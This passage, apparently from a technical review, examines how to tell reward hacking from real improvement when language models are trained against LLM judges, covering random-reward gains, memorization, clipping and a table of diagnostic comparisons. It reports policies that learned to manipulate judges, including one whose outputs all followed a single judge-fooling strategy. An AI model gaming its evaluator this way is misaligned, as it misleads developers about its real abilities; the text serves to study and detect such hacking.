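Even this comparison has a weakness, because a policy that is learning may replace a careless error with a subtle one on the same problem. For example, it may set up the problem correctly and make a mistake only in the last sum. The judge is then more likely to accept the answer, but the answer is also closer to being right.

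A run trained on true labels can help here too. If its wrong answers become just as acceptable to the judge as those from a run trained on the judge's reward, training in general has made errors harder to spot. If they don't, the judge's reward is the likely cause. Wang's control runs allow this comparison because the judge scored every answer without affecting the reward. Wen and colleagues found a difference of this kind with human evaluators.

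### Improvement from a reward that carries no information

Sensitivity tests can also mislead when a policy does improve, because the improvement may not come from anything the reward measured. In the best-known example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 or 0 chosen by coin toss. This reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its discrimination is zero throughout. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for training on true labels. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested box format added 13.8.

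Llama and OLMo models mostly performed about the same or got worse with these rewards. The gains also nearly vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data was collected. There, rewards other than the true labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change. If ε is the limit, an update can't raise a token's probability above

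(1 + ε) × its old probability

With a clipping threshold of ε = 0.2, a token with 80% probability can rise to 96%, while one with 5% can rise only to 6%. They argue that random updates therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, runs gained or lost accuracy by chance.

One such habit was writing Python code in the reasoning without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with at most 35% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so a large part of the gain was available without training.

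Shao and colleagues also rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", and the Qwen2.5-Math models improved. When the same word triggered reward in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, their policies became much worse at arithmetic. The difference arose because writing code correlated with better answers in the Qwen2.5-Math models and with worse answers in Egashira and colleagues' policies.

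### Competing explanations for the random-reward gains

Another possible explanation is that the model memorized test problems from its training data, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* considers the main cause. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the effect to particular layers that switch the network from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Memorized answers may not fully explain the effect, since Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions were changed.

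Some of the reported gain may only reflect understated starting accuracies. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting accuracies that were far too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly. A poor prompt or the wrong answer format can make a model look weak, and training may then teach it little more than the format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much better without the official chat template, and that much of its apparent gain from training only brought it up to that score.

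Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping or contamination fully explains the gains. They calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal and mainly makes the policy more certain of its answers, which isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to the model's existing accuracy, since an accurate model gives few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

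That explanation doesn't fit a later experiment by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after its developers had added a curated mixture of high-quality data. Both versions trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the later version had written them, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points. Both versions trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so that number can't explain why the later version gained more.

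The test used newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the models can't have memorized. When the later version generated its own answers during training, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. These gains are erratic. Across 12 checkpoints from the same stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They suggest that such training makes existing abilities easier for the model to use, but acknowledge that it may only teach a better way of producing answers.

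They also prove that training with a random reward follows the same distribution of paths whatever the answer key is. Random reward is therefore completely truth-independent, but these runs aren't hacking, because the pass rate stays at about the level of the coin toss. A developer could train against an almost uninformative judge, see accuracy rise and wrongly credit the judge. Shao and colleagues now write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

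A run with random rewards guards against this mistake. If a policy gains 20 points with the judge's rewards and 18 with random ones, the judge's verdicts can account for little of the gain. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting runs with random and format-only rewards, along with results from more than one model family and from benchmarks newer than the model. Several runs are necessary because results with random rewards vary so much.

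### When the gold check is itself a judge

The comparisons so far assume that the policy hasn't learned to fool the gold check. That is reasonable for an answer key but not always for a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge for general user requests. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of these judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first.

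Policies trained against judges without reasoning showed the familiar overoptimization pattern, in which training scores rose to the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, and the reference score climbed rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Anyone looking only at these two scores would have concluded that the policies were genuinely improving.

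The researchers then read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy that had learned to manipulate judges instead of doing what users asked. All 100 followed the same strategy. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the strategy did not stop it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%).

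The judges' agreement with the reference judge gave little warning of the outcome. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the best reasoning judge 89.3. When Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges without examples of the reference judge's reasoning, policies fooled the training judges but no longer scored well with the reference judge. The examples probably mattered because a judge that closely imitates the reference shares its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one can exploit the other. A useful gold check therefore has to make fewer mistakes than the training judge and also make different ones.

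A program can also be a faulty gold check. Wang at first counted an answer only if it followed a required marker, but some policies stopped writing the marker during training. Under this strict check, accuracy fell to 1% and 6% in two runs of the 0.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-7B judge. A more lenient check showed no loss, so the apparent drop came from the change of format.

The lenient check also made mistakes. When the marker was missing, it took the last number in the answer, so for a sentence ending "240 oysters in 2 hours" it took 2 instead of 240. Of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, 17 were correct. Twelve of those were among the 50 answers from the 1.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-7B judge. Correcting for such errors lowered the depth of hacking in that pair from 0.41 to 0.37.

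### Tasks with no agreed correct answer

Essays and personal advice may have no correct answer, in which case TPR, FPR and discrimination are undefined. Testers can use people's preferences in place of correctness, but then they are measuring sensitivity to what people like, which may include length, flattery and confident errors.

When a correct answer exists but nobody knows it, the policy's own majority answer can work as a substitute at first, but it can't serve as an independent check on the policy because it changes with the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37% of majority answers were correct but 92% of the resulting rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and were still marked wrong. In another run, the accuracy of such rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the rewards themselves kept rising.

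Parts of an open-ended task often have an agreed answer. A tester can check whether the sources cited in an essay exist, whether its factual claims are true and whether it keeps to a word limit. A tester can also deliberately damage good responses, for example by reversing a conclusion or deleting the evidence for it, and see whether the judge's score falls. This measures the judge's sensitivity to faults that people agree on, but the tester can't use it to tell whether the judge's preference between two sound essays is right.

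The rubric needs its own test because it can leave something out, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge can't fix such an omission. In a study they cite, policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubric writers had seen reference answers. To find such gaps, experts need to compare responses from before and after training without seeing the rubric. If the experts disagree about which response is better, a fall in one group's ratings of the policy may reflect a difference in values rather than hacking.

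### Which comparisons justify calling a gain hacking?

No single comparison is enough, because each leaves an innocent explanation open. Together, those in the table make a strong case.

| Comparison | Result that points to hacking | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and gold accuracy on new questions, with the same decoding method throughout | Reward rises and accuracy doesn't rise to match | The policy has improved |
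| An unchanged judge's verdicts on questions the policy gets wrong at both checkpoints | The judge accepts more of the wrong answers | The judge or the mix of errors has changed |
| The same training with true labels | Accuracy rises more, and the remaining errors fool the judge less | The recipe couldn't have helped, or all training makes errors subtler |
| A human reading of accepted answers that the gold check marks wrong | Nearly all are really wrong | The gold check is faulty |

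If accuracy has risen too, a run with random rewards is also needed to show how much of the gain came from the judge's verdicts. When the gold check is itself a judge, people should also read the accepted answers it marks right, because Liu and colleagues' policies fooled both judges.

Wang's 1.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-3B judge nearly meets all these conditions. The judge accepted 69% of the policy's held-out answers before training and 90% after, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. On problems the policy had always missed, the depth of hacking reached 0.66. True labels improved the same policy by 5.4 points. Wang read 20 of the accepted wrong answers, and only one was arguably right, because the problem was ambiguous. The evidence is weaker for the 0.5B policy with the Qwen2.5-7B judge, where accuracy stayed at 33% and true labels did not clearly do better.

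Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, true performance must also fall below its starting level. The 0.5B policy's drop to 2% with the OLMo judge easily meets this condition, but a fall from 61% to 59% is too small to distinguish from chance. An average can hide a larger loss in one category of questions, so testers should apply the definition to each category as well.

A policy can also improve and hack in the same run. In that case, its accuracy rises by less than it would with true labels, and the judge accepts more of its persistent errors than it does in the control run. These comparisons can show that hacking has occurred, but not whether the exploit would work if a different answer were correct. Testing that requires changing the reference answer, the question or the suspected feature of the response, then grading the response again.
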